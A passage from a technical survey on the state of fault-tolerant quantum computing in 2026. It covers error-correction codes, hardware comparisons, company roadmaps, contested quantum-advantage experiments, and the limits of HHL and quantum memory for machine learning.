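Several decoders now process checks fast enough. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that a decoder called Rapids handled more than a million rounds per second for a distance-19 surface code on a single programmable chip, slightly faster than Willow produces them. IBM has decoded a different family of codes in under 480 nanoseconds, according to I-Connect007's *IBM Introduces Next-Generation Quantum Processors and Breakthrough Software for Fault-Tolerant Computing*. Trapped-ion machines give the decoder far more time. Lavasani and colleagues' neural decoders took 0.35 to 0.52 milliseconds per round at distance 7, about ten times faster than Helios produces checks. The team still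 decoded its results after the experiment, because Clifford gates don't require immediate decoding.

The logical clock speed is how many dependent logical operations a machine can perform per second. With Willow's cycle of 1.1 microseconds and a distance-27 code, a lattice-surgery measurement takes about 30 microseconds. Adding the 63-microsecond decoder delay from Google's real-time test gives 93 microseconds per T gate, or roughly 11,000 T gates per second. At that speed, a chain of 100 million T gates would take about 2.6 hours. A trapped-ion machine taking a few milliseconds per T gate would need several days. Programs that can perform many T gates in parallel would finish sooner.

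Even the faster machine is much slower than a classical processor. A classical core completes a basic step in about a third of a nanosecond, some 100,000 times faster than a 30-microsecond logical operation. Under the earlier break-even formula for quadratic speedups, a Grover search would need to cover more than 10¹⁰ items to beat even a single core.

### Codes with longer connections

A surface code stores one logical qubit per patch, and each patch needs hundreds or thousands of physical qubits, according to the previous section's estimates. Quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes can store many logical qubits in one block. Each check in these codes involves only a few qubits, and each qubit is involved in only a few checks, however large the block is. The surface code also fits this definition, but researchers usually reserve the name "quantum LDPC" for codes that also connect distant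 qubits.

The best-known example is the "gross" code, which uses 144 data qubits and 144 check qubits to store 12 logical qubits at distance 12, or 24 physical qubits per logical qubit. Twelve surface-code patches of the same distance would need 3,444 physical qubits, at 2d² − 1 per patch. According to *Certified decoding of quantum LDPC codes* (2026), simulations at a physical error rate of 0.1% show that the gross code needs about a tenth as many physical qubits as the surface code for equal performance.

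That figure applies to storage. The benefit for computation is less clear, because logical gates need extra qubits and the twelve logical qubits in a block can fail together. *Efficient Routing of Quantum LDPC Codes on Programmable 2D Toric Architectures* (2026) cites an IBM design that would fit 16 to 17 times as many logical qubits as a surface-code machine of the same size, but would have at most 5.8 times the capacity for T gates.

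The gross code's hardware is much harder to build than the surface code's. Each qubit connects to six others instead of four, and some of these are far away. *Efficient Routing* counts 324 long-range couplers, the longest spanning about 23 qubit spacings. By April 2026 researchers had tested only one code of this family, a small version with 18 data qubits, four logical qubits and 32 long-range couplers. Its two-qubit gates had an average error rate of 0.98%, but in simulations the gross code begins to help only when the error rate is below roughly 0.7%.

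IBM built a 112-qubit chip called Loon in 2025 to test the necessary parts, including couplers between distant qubits. In Live Science's *IBM unveils two new quantum processors*, IBM representative Dial warned that the chip can serve as a fault-tolerant memory only if every copy of these parts works extremely well, and that few chips might meet that standard at first.

Ions and atoms can form long-range connections by moving. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) used Helios to run a code that stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. Comparable surface codes need about 3.5 times as many. Random operations on the two logical qubits had an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻³ for unprotected qubits. The team discarded no runs.

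Theorists keep finding denser codes. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a design by Caltech and the company Oratomic that encodes 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits. In simulations, the design failed twice in 15 billion logical operations.

### The machines of late 2026

Comparisons of logical qubits need care because many experiments only detect errors and don't correct them. A code of distance 2 can reveal a single error but can't locate it, so researchers have to discard the run. The share of runs that pass every check falls steeply as programs get longer, so this method works only for short programs, and long ones need error correction.

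| | Superconducting | Trapped ion | Neutral atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example machines | Google Willow, IBM Nighthawk | Quantinuum Helios | Harvard and QuEra arrays, Infleqtion Sqale |
| Physical qubits | 105 (Willow), 120 (Nighthawk) | 98 | up to 448 in logical experiments |
| Typical two-qubit error | 0.1% to 0.4% | about 0.1% | about 0.5% |
| Typical two-qubit gate time | tens of nanoseconds | tens of microseconds or more, plus time to move ions | under a microsecond, plus time to move atoms |
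| Best logical result | storage error of 0.077% per cycle at distance 7 | storage error of 0.0005% per cycle at distance 7 | errors 2.14 times below threshold in a four-round test |
| Treatment of errors | corrected | corrected | corrected in this test, only detected in runs with the most logical qubits |

Quantinuum's record is for storing a logical qubit, but it is easy to misread as a record for computing with one. In October 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced a "logical fidelity" of 99.9995%, or five errors in a million operations, and its chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, used the same description in Stevens (2026), *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center*. In the underlying experiment by Lavasani and colleagues, an "operation" is one cycle of error checks on a single stored logical qubit. The error rate for logical two-qubit operations was about 14 times higher, and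 the experiment included no T gates. Both the storage test and the two-qubit test corrected errors and calculated their error rates from all runs.

Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase have also run complete algorithms on logical qubits. One was QAOA, an optimization method that alternates between two kinds of circuit and tunes their settings to improve the answer. The other was HHL, a method for solving systems of linear equations. The largest QAOA run used 12 logical qubits, 97 physical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. At one fault per thousand gates, only about one run in eight would avoid gate faults, and the encoding would have to handle faults in the rest. The qubits were error-corrected and the building blocks were fault-tolerant, but the researchers did not show that the whole computation was. Quantum.world's summary gives no discard rate.

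Neutral-atom machines have used more logical qubits, mostly with error detection. *What quantum computer to buy?* (Krasnok, 2026) describes circuits with 48 logical qubits and 228 logical two-qubit gates on a machine with up to 280 atoms. Those logical qubits used distance-2 codes, so the machine could detect errors but not correct them. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the same was true of the 30 logical qubits Infleqtion encoded in 80 atoms. A later experiment with up to 448 atoms corrected errors and reached the below-threshold result in the table, but over only four rounds of checks.

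The newest results on superconducting chips concern T states, and the method relies on error detection and discards most attempts. The quality of a logical qubit depends heavily on its location on the chip. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) compared 88 positions for a distance-3 code on one Nighthawk chip. Over five rounds, the chance of a logical error ranged from 3.4% to 17.2% for one type of stored state and from 6.0% to 39.8% for another. A large code has to use poor areas of a chip as well as good ones, so results from the best spot can be misleading. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run circuits with 70 logical qubits.

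### Company plans to 2033

Several companies have published targets for fault-tolerant machines. IBM's roadmap is the most detailed, and *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* (2026) collects the figures for two trapped-ion companies, Quantinuum and IonQ.

| Target date | Company and machine | Logical qubits | Logical gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | IBM Starling | 200 | 100 million |
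| 2029 | Quantinuum Apollo | hundreds | millions |
| 2030 | IonQ | 80,000 | no figure in the survey |
| 2033 or later | IBM Blue Jay | 2,000 | 1 billion |

Google has published milestones toward a useful error-corrected computer. The Finnish company IQM aims for fault-tolerant computing by 2030. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes a path to 10,000 to 100,000 physical qubits and hundreds of logical qubits, with significant technical challenges along the way.

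At the error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ in the Helios results, a program of about 14,000 logical two-qubit operations would have a 37% chance of finishing without an error. Starling's 100 million gates would need an error rate near 10⁻⁸, about 7,000 times lower. Lavasani and colleagues measured a ninefold improvement between distances 3 and 5, with a plausible range of 5 to 17. If each further increase of two in distance gave the same improvement, distance 13 would be roughly enough. Their code uses 13, 37 and 73 qubits at distances 3, 5 and 7, and the same pattern gives 253 at distance 13. Two hundred logical qubits would then take about 50,000 ions, not counting any needed for magic states, compared with the 98 in Helios.

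The published plans therefore depend on denser codes and better gates. IonQ aims to get 80,000 logical qubits from 2 million physical ones, which is only 25 for each logical qubit, about the same as the gross code. Berthusen and colleagues' simulations suggest that their 20-qubit code could reach error rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ if Helios had gates as good as those in some small test devices. A hundred such blocks would hold 200 logical qubits in 2,000 data ions, with additional ions needed for the checks.

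Earlier plans have a mixed record. In June 2025, IBM (2025) scheduled its Loon chip for that year, and it arrived on time. Kookaburra, which combines logic with quantum memory, was to follow in 2026, and Cockatoo, which links two such modules, in 2027. IBM also aimed to see the first examples of quantum advantage in 2026. Vellante (2026) writes in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* that this goal is generally considered met.

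IBM has changed other parts of its plan. It had intended to link nine Nighthawk processors in 2027 but will now link two larger ones, as Holwerda (2026) notes in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*. The planned total remains above 1,000 physical qubits. QuEra's roadmap called for 30 logical qubits in 2025 and 100 in 2026. The largest neutral-atom run described above used 48 logical qubits and detected errors without correcting them.

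All of these dates are companies' goals for their own products, and companies have commercial reasons to be optimistic. Krasnok advises buyers that a roadmap "is not evidence of anything delivered today". Vellante thinks an impact on industry is still years away, although IBM hopes to demonstrate one by 2028. IBM's date for Starling had not changed by late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. To meet it, IBM has about three years to make hundreds of long-range couplers work reliably on each chip, connect many chips, and supply T states with error rates far below those in the Nighthawk experiment.

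## Tasks on which quantum processors have beaten supercomputers

Today's quantum processors make too many errors to run long programs, such as those for factoring, but they can finish short ones of a few thousand gates. Since 2019 several teams have looked for short programs that no supercomputer can match. *Benchmarking quantum advantage*, from the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website that collects such claims, defines quantum advantage as doing a task more efficiently, cheaply or accurately than any known classical method. A better classical method can therefore cancel an advantage long after the experiment. How much a result matters for AI also depends on whether anyone can check the answer, whether the answer is useful, and whether AI systems ever need to compute it.

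### Random circuit sampling

The task is to sample strings of 0s and 1s with the probabilities set by a circuit of randomly chosen gates. In each cycle, the processor applies a random gate to each qubit and then a two-qubit gate to pairs of neighbours, changing the pairs from cycle to cycle. After a few dozen cycles it measures all the qubits, which gives one string. It repeats the same circuit, often a million times, to collect more strings. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, in a pattern specific to that circuit.

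A 53-qubit circuit has 9 × 10¹⁵ possible outputs, so the same string almost never appears twice and nobody can check the probabilities by counting. Researchers instead use a score called linear cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB). For each string x that the processor produced, a classical computer calculates p(x), the probability that an error-free machine would produce it. For n qubits the score is

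XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x) over the samples) − 1

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce its four possible strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Strings guessed at random have an average ideal probability of 0.25, which gives a score of 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. An error-free machine produces the likely strings more often, so its average is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365 and its score is 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. In large random circuits, an error-free machine scores about 1. For a machine with errors, the score is roughly the fraction of runs without any, and physicists use it to estimate fidelity, or how close the actual state is to the ideal one.

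The most direct way to simulate the circuit is to store all 2ⁿ amplitudes of the n-qubit state and update them gate by gate. At 53 qubits this takes about 72 petabytes of memory, and every added qubit doubles it. Tensor-network methods avoid storing the full state by representing each gate as a small table of numbers and merging the tables one by one until a single number is left, the amplitude of one output string. The tables grow as they merge, and the order of merging determines how large they get. They stay manageable in a shallow circuit, but in a deep one entanglement connects all the qubits and the largest table becomes about as big as the full state.

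*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth for circuits on 78 qubits. Calculating one amplitude takes about 5 × 10¹² operations at 16 cycles and 2 × 10²⁷ at 36 cycles, beyond which the number hardly changes. A classical program needs about ten such calculations for each sample. However, it only has to be as accurate as the quantum processor, so it can imitate one with a fidelity of 0.001 by doing about a thousandth of the work.

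### Sycamore, Willow and Nighthawk

In 2019, Google made the first claim that a quantum processor had beaten a supercomputer. Its 53-qubit Sycamore processor produced a million samples in 200 seconds, a task Google estimated would take the Summit supercomputer 10,000 years. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate applied to one particular algorithm and was not a lower bound. IBM soon lowered the estimate to two and a half days. Better tensor-network methods then cut the actual time to days on a small cluster of GPUs, and later to hours and minutes. *Quantum Technologies* cites a simulation that took 304 seconds on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer with 41.9 million cores. A later simulation produced better samples than Sycamore had, in less time.

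In December 2024 Google announced that Willow had completed a random circuit sampling task in under five minutes. It estimated that Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, would need 10²⁵ years, assuming the best tensor-network methods of the time and a realistic limit on memory. With unlimited memory, the estimate fell to about 300 million years. The estimate for Sycamore had been 10,000 years, about a billion times longer than the 304-second simulation. The same improvement would reduce Willow's estimates to 10¹⁶ years with limited memory and less than four months with unlimited memory. Nobody can check Willow's samples directly either, because calculating their probabilities is as hard as simulating the circuit, so Google inferred the fidelity from smaller and simplified circuits.

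Sedrakyan and most of his colleagues work at BlueQubit, a quantum software company. They used IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk r2 through its ordinary cloud service, without special calibration. Their largest circuits had 78 qubits, 40 cycles and 1,330 two-qubit gates, and a million samples took 22 seconds. The team estimates that the Frontier supercomputer would need 1,200 years if it had unlimited memory and stored every amplitude. It estimates 2.7 million years for the tensor-network method.

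The fidelity of these circuits was only about 0.00018, or one good run in 5,500. Sedrakyan and colleagues estimated it in two indirect ways. They cut the circuit into three or four patches small enough to simulate, scored each patch and multiplied the scores. They also ran random circuits followed by their exact inverses and counted how often the processor returned to its starting state. The two estimates agreed. The million samples alone could not have confirmed the fidelity, even if every probability were known, because random variation would change the score by about 0.001, several times the fidelity itself.

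A high score doesn't prove that a machine ran the circuit. A classical program can cut the circuit in half, sample each half separately and match Nighthawk's score with far less computation, although its true fidelity would be around 10⁻⁸. The estimates of 1,200 years and 2.7 million years are for simulating the full circuit, which is much harder than matching the score.

### IBM's certified sampling experiment

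*Summer 2022 Quantum Supremacy Updates* (Aaronson, 2022) lists three criteria for an ideal demonstration: it runs on near-term hardware, a classical computer can easily check the result, and theory gives good reason to expect the advantage to last as problems grow. Every task known at the time met at most two of them. Random circuit sampling is hard to check classically, and Shor's algorithm needs more advanced hardware.

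In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced an experiment intended to make sampling more trustworthy. IBM quoted Jay Gambetta, who directs IBM Research, as saying that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". The experiment ran a circuit with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates in about 15 minutes. Of the 70 qubits, 27 were check qubits, enough to detect many errors but not to correct them.

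The method begins with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate. The correct output of such a circuit always passes a long list of parity tests, so measuring a random selection of them gives the fidelity. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, used this method on a revised circuit with 64 qubits and 12 check qubits, discarding every run in which a check qubit detected an error. They kept only one run in 2,600, but the fidelity rose 131-fold to 0.38.

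The team then makes the circuit hard to simulate by inserting T gates, but only where they don't affect the checks. On IBM's hardware, software performs a T gate by adjusting later control pulses, which adds no noise. The same errors should therefore occur as before, and the checks should catch the same ones. A few errors that were harmless in the Clifford circuit could do damage in the new one, but in simulations this lowered the fidelity by only about 0.01. From this the team concludes, with 95% confidence, that the hard circuit's fidelity is at least 0.349, almost 2,000 times that of the Nighthawk samples. The certificate still relies on assumptions about the hardware, including noiseless T gates, so it can't convince someone who sees only the output strings.

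### How classical computers caught up

In August 2026, soon after the 70-qubit circuit was announced, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) showed how to simulate it on classical hardware. An ordinary simulation steps through time and has to track 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Because the circuit's qubits lie in a line, the paper's method can instead move from one qubit to the next, tracking only the gates that connect the two sides. Each pair of neighbours interacts in every second layer, so 70 layers give 35 such gates and a table of 2³⁵ numbers. The table takes 256 gibibytes, regardless of the number of T gates, and fits across eight GPUs.

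The team used 256 GPUs to calculate the probabilities of all 2,051 published output strings in 37 minutes. These probabilities supported IBM's fidelity figure, but the team estimated that a classical computer could produce equally good samples in about 11 minutes, compared with 16 for the quantum run.

IBM and Chicago replaced the line with a ring, which forces this kind of sweep to track two boundaries at once. They also invited the three critics to join as co-authors. The revised circuit had 64 qubits and 314 T gates, and the quantum processor produced 1,389 samples from it in 870 seconds. In November, Qiu and colleagues produced the same number on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. They also took 1,265 seconds to sample an earlier 70-qubit circuit, which the experimenters had estimated would take up to 10²⁵ seconds classically.

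The weakness came from the error checks. A check on the final state can detect errors from much earlier in the circuit, so good checks leave few early places where they would not detect a T gate. In the 64-qubit circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50. Late T gates affect few later operations and add little to the work of simulating the circuit on a classical computer. When Qiu and colleagues moved six T gates to random places in the first half, the circuit became too hard for their program to simulate.

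Within a week of that classical result, the experimenters posted another circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. It is beyond Qiu and colleagues' methods, but its certified fidelity is only 0.162. Nobody has proved that more early T gates must weaken the certificate, and Qiu and colleagues found counterexamples to the simplest versions of that claim.

### The public tracker

These exchanges took place on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, which a group of classical and quantum computing organizations launched in 2025, according to IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*. Teams post their circuits, results and running times, and anyone can submit a classical solution. The site has three categories: measured physical quantities; problems such as finding a lowest energy, where any valid answer sets a limit on the true one; and problems whose answers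 a classical computer can check.

For some problems, it can be hard to tell whether the quantum or the classical computer did better. In one 49-qubit problem listed in Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers*, IBM processors gave values between 0.649 and 0.662 in about 70 minutes. A classical program on an Apple personal computer gave 0.619 in 25 minutes, and a different classical method gave 0.88 or 0.94, depending on how the researchers rescaled its result. The table doesn't include the exact value, so readers can't tell from it which result is closest. Algorithmiq, which designed the problem, argues for the quantum result because runs on five hardware configurations with different noise agreed with one another.

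"Peaked" circuits are easier to judge because their designers choose the gates so that one secret output string is far more likely than any other, and a solver either finds it or doesn't. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025) introduced a set of them with an open invitation to classical challengers. On one 49-qubit example in the Quantum Advantage Tracker, an IBM quantum processor needed 633 seconds plus 197 seconds of classical processing. IBM's own classical entry in the tracker found the string in 38 seconds on a single GPU.

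### Quantum Echoes

*Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) describes Google's Quantum Echoes experiment. Unlike random circuit sampling, which gives different strings each time, the experiment measures a number that any sufficiently accurate quantum computer should reproduce.

Willow starts with its qubits in a known state and runs a random circuit, U, that spreads information across all of them. It then applies a "butterfly" gate to one qubit and runs U in reverse. Without the butterfly gate, the forward and reverse runs would cancel and a chosen measurement qubit would return to its original value, so its average would be exactly 1. With the gate, the disturbance can spread, and the average changes by an amount that depends on U. Scientific American compares this to scrambling a Rubik's cube, adding one twist and then reversing the scramble. Physicists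 call the average an out-of-time-order correlator, or OTOC. In the second-order version, the processor runs the whole sequence twice, with a gate on the measurement qubit in between.

The second round makes classical simulation much harder. Many sequences of changes contribute to the result, some positively and some negatively, and much of their effect cancels. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a total from random samples, work well when the contributions are all positive but poorly when they cancel. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) report in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* that a Monte Carlo method could reproduce first-order correlators efficiently on up to 40 qubits, and probably on 95 with a lot of computing power. No method that Google tried could do the same for second-order correlators on 65 qubits.

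Each of those 65-qubit circuits took Willow 2.1 hours and would take Frontier an estimated 3.2 years, according to *Quantum Advantage* (2026). Google's claim of a 13,000-fold speedup comes from this comparison. The team judged accuracy by how well the results matched the differences between individual random circuits, because classical computers can easily calculate the average over many circuits. Google researchers spent about ten person-years testing nine classical algorithms, according to *A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, 2025). Bermejo and colleagues, also at Google, later tested another method, which had overturned earlier claims of quantum advantage. With moderate computing resources, it already failed on 23 qubits.

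According to the *Peer Review File*, Nature's reviewers were impressed by the experiment but less sure about the advantage. One reviewer objected that the correlator has to fade slowly for a noisy processor to measure it, but a slowly fading signal may also contain little enough information for a better classical algorithm to compress. The revision did not resolve this objection for the reviewer, who also knew of no theorem that gives an exponential advantage for this task. Another reviewer asked for a comparison with neural quantum states, a method that uses neural networks to represent quantum systems. The description of the advantage was also changed from "practical" to "experimental".

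Google calls the result verifiable because another quantum processor can repeat the measurement. That is currently the realistic way to check a 65-qubit circuit, because classical computers can check only smaller ones.

### Whether any of this is AI computing

None of these tasks is part of training or running a neural network. A random circuit has no input data, and its output is useful mainly for testing hardware. One proposed use for random circuit sampling is to produce random numbers that a user can certify as newly generated, but AI training doesn't need this certification. Quantum Echoes has the clearest potential use, in working out the structure of molecules.

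*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) calls the correlator measurement "the first known example of an AI-relevant algorithm" on which a quantum computer outperformed classical supercomputers. It argues that correlators can help to infer the structure of molecules from magnetic resonance data, and that AI models could learn from the results. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing group.

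The claim combines two separate experiments. The 65-qubit circuits that outran classical methods were random and did not represent any molecule. In the other, potentially useful experiment, Google used Willow to study two small organic molecules, but Mi and Kechedzhi describe that work as "not yet beyond classical". Ezratty adds in *Understanding Google Echoes* that the molecular experiment used a different algorithm. The advantage so far applies to circuits with no known use in AI.

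A future processor could combine the two and produce training data for scientific AI models, but at Willow's speed of 2.1 hours per value, 1,000 training examples would take about 88 days.

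## Quantum algorithms for machine learning and the cost of loading data

The circuits on which quantum processors have beaten supercomputers take almost no input, whereas machine learning starts from very large datasets. Since 2008, theorists have published quantum algorithms for machine learning that appear exponentially faster than classical methods. Many build on one algorithm for solving linear equations. Its speedup applies only to the calculation, but a user also has to load the data into a quantum state and get a usable answer out.

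### The HHL algorithm for linear equations

Fitting a line to data by least squares leads to a system of linear equations, as do many older machine-learning methods. Such a system has the form Ax = b, where A is a known N × N matrix, b is a list of N known numbers and x is a list of N unknowns. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) introduced a quantum method for such systems, called HHL after their initials, in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*.

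HHL starts from a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of b:

|b⟩ = b₁|1⟩ + b₂|2⟩ + … + b_N|N⟩

Forty qubits have enough amplitudes to encode a list of a trillion numbers. Before loading the list, the user scales the numbers so that their squares add up to 1.

The algorithm relies on the eigenvectors of A, which are the lists of numbers that A only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, λ. Any b is a sum of eigenvectors, and solving the equations means dividing each part of that sum by its own λ. The quantum computer does this in three steps:

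1. It applies an operation called e^(iAt), which it builds from A, for a superposition of many durations t. Each eigenvector's phase turns at a rate that depends on its λ. A Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm, then writes λ into a spare set of qubits.
2. It rotates one extra qubit so that the amplitude of |1⟩ is C/λ, where C is a constant small enough to keep every amplitude at or below 1.
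3. It reverses the first step to clear the spare qubits, and measures the extra one. After a result of 1, the remaining qubits hold the solution. After a 0, the run has failed.

A system with two unknowns shows the arithmetic. Let the rows of A be (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾), and let b be (1, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue ½. Half of each adds up to b. Dividing each half by its eigenvalue gives ½(1, 1) + 1(1, −1) = (1.5, −0.5), which solves the equations. HHL produces this solution as the quantum state

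|x⟩ = (3|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√10

and with C = ½ the final measurement succeeds five times in eight. Measuring |x⟩ gives 0 with 90% probability and 1 with 10%. It never displays the numbers 1.5 and −0.5.

With N unknowns, reading out the whole solution takes at least N runs, which cancels the speedup. HHL is useful when someone needs only a summary, such as the total weight of some group of unknowns or the similarity of two solutions. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the simple example of a system whose unknowns are all 1 or −1, where the state |x⟩ can be used to estimate the fraction that are −1.

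The number of steps needed to produce |x⟩ grows roughly as

log(N) × s² × κ² / ε

Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, and ε is the error in the output state. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which was 2 in the example. A large κ means small errors in b cause large errors in x. Conjugate gradient, one of the best classical methods, takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps for a common class of matrices. HHL's running time therefore depends far less on N but more on κ and ε.

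With s = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, HHL needs about 2 billion steps to solve a system with a million unknowns, and the classical method needs about 460 million. With a trillion unknowns, HHL needs 4 billion steps and the classical method needs 460 trillion, or 115,000 times as many. But with logical operations roughly 100,000 times slower than classical steps, HHL would only about match a single classical core even at a trillion unknowns.

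Later algorithms need much less computation. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015) replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε) in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the best solvers use the matrix about κ log(κ/ε) times. In this example, that is about 900 uses for each copy of |x⟩. Estimating a summary to a precision of 0.01 by repeated measurement takes on the order of 10,000 copies, and better solvers don't remove this factor.

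There is good evidence that the exponential speedup is real for some matrices. Harrow and colleagues showed how to encode any quantum computation as a system of linear equations, so a classical method that always matched HHL could simulate every quantum computer efficiently, which most computer scientists consider impossible. However, the encoded systems are artificial and look nothing like a typical dataset.

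### Aaronson's four conditions

Aaronson's 2015 essay *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms: Read the Fine Print* sets out four conditions for an exponential speedup from HHL. If any one of them is not met, the running time can grow as a power of N, and the exponential speedup is lost.

- The computer must prepare |b⟩ quickly. It can do so if a simple formula gives the entries of b. Otherwise it needs a special quantum memory, and the entries must either be fairly uniform in size or come with extra stored information, such as running totals of their squares.
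- It must apply e^(iAt) quickly. This is possible if each row of A has few nonzero entries and the computer can look up their positions and values, and for some other special kinds of matrix.
- The condition number κ must stay small as N grows.
- The user must need only limited statistical information about x. Learning one particular entry generally takes about N repetitions.

These conditions are demanding. A language model's weight matrices, for example, consist mostly of nonzero numbers learned in training. No short formula generates these numbers, so a quantum computer would have to load them all.

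The conditions also affect how HHL should be compared with classical algorithms. HHL can't solve arbitrary linear systems in logarithmic time, so the fair comparison is with classical algorithms that estimate the same summary for the same restricted systems. A specialized classical method may be able to do that quickly. By 2015, Aaronson knew of one attempt to work out an application from start to finish, a calculation of how radio waves scatter off smooth objects. It met all four conditions, partly because its input came from formulas, but its inventors could not rule out an equally fast classical method.

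Quantum algorithms for clustering, classification and data fitting followed HHL, and Aaronson found that all of them inherited many of its limitations.

### Why quantum memory may cancel the gain

Any circuit that loads N unrelated numbers into amplitudes needs a number of gates proportional to N. *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026), a review of data encoding, gives the best known count as about 11/12 × N controlled-NOT gates, or a trillion for a 40-qubit state. The number of T gates, which take more resources, can grow as slowly as √N. With enough extra qubits, many gates can run at once and the loading time grows only as log N, but this requires hardware about as large as the dataset.

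Quantum random-access memory, or QRAM, is a proposed device for this job. It holds a table of data x₁, x₂, … and turns an address into an address paired with its data:

|j⟩|0⟩ → |j⟩|x_j⟩

A quantum random access memory (QRAM) takes a superposition of all the addresses in a table and returns a superposition of all the address-value pairs in a single query. If the table also contains suitable running totals, a few dozen queries are enough to prepare |b⟩, the quantum state that encodes a vector b, for a trillion entries. Many of the exponential speedups in quantum machine learning assume that such a query is fast and uses few resources.

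Comparing quantum memory with ordinary memory is misleading, as Jaques and Rattew explain in *QRAM* (2023). A classical memory chip can send a signal along one path to one cell, but a quantum query over all addresses has to interact with every cell. In most quantum hardware, a gate is a pulse that control electronics send to a qubit, so a query to N cells takes about N pulses. Sending them in parallel requires something like N small classical processors.

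Those processors could do other computations instead. Aaronson points out that a purely classical machine with a separate processor for each stored number could solve Ax = b in about log² N steps. Jaques and Rattew call this forgone computation an opportunity cost and account for it in several algorithms. For matrix inversion, the quantum advantage falls from exponential to polynomial at best. For one search problem from codebreaking, the control electronics would find the answer faster than the quantum computer they control.

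This argument applies to "active" QRAM, in which something outside the memory drives every step. In a "passive" QRAM, a signal would travel through the device and return on its own, as light passes through a set of lenses, so the memory would not need a processor for each cell. But a device that runs without outside control during a query can't correct errors, so each component would need an error rate near zero. The device would also act only on physical qubits, yet have to work with the error-corrected qubits in the rest of the computer. Jaques and Rattew found problems in every passive design they examined and concluded that existing proposals are unlikely to produce one that scales and uses few resources.

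Some QRAM designs limit how far an error spreads, but *Heterogeneously error-corrected QRAMs* (2025) argues that long algorithms with many queries still need active correction, and that the surface code would require a very large number of qubits. If each item takes one logical qubit, and each logical qubit takes 1,457 physical qubits (Willow's figure for an error rate of 10⁻⁶), a memory for a trillion items would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ physical qubits. With the gross code, which uses 24 physical qubits per logical qubit, it would still need 24 trillion. *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (2026) proposes a lower-overhead code that exploits the limited set of states a valid query can pass through, and tests it in classical simulations, but the hardware still grows in proportion to the data.

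Small QRAMs are more promising than large ones. In chemistry programs, for example, a small table of values precomputed on a classical computer can replace a lengthy quantum calculation.

### Classical sampling can match some quantum speedups

QRAM also gives quantum algorithms an advantage that earlier comparisons with classical algorithms overlooked. A memory organized so that a quantum computer can prepare |v⟩ quickly also lets a classical computer pick an index i at random with probability v_i², the same probability as when measuring |v⟩. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that a classical algorithm using such samples can match one of the best-known exponential speedups in quantum machine learning.

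The basic trick is short. Suppose u and v are two lists of N numbers, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1, and a program needs their inner product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_N v_N, a standard measure of similarity. It picks an index i with probability u_i² and records the ratio v_i/u_i. The average of these ratios is

Σ u_i² × (v_i/u_i) = Σ u_i v_i

which is the inner product. For u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the program records 1.33 in 36% of cases and 0.75 in 64%, for an average of 0.96, the correct answer. The spread of the ratios doesn't grow with N, so an error of about 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 samples whether the lists have a thousand entries or a trillion.

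In 2015, Aaronson noticed that classical sampling is at most quadratically slower than a quantum algorithm for sorting data into two clusters, if the data are uniform enough for simple loading from a QRAM to work. The quantum algorithm estimates inner products to precision ε in about log(N)/ε steps, and classical sampling on such data takes about log(N)/ε² steps.

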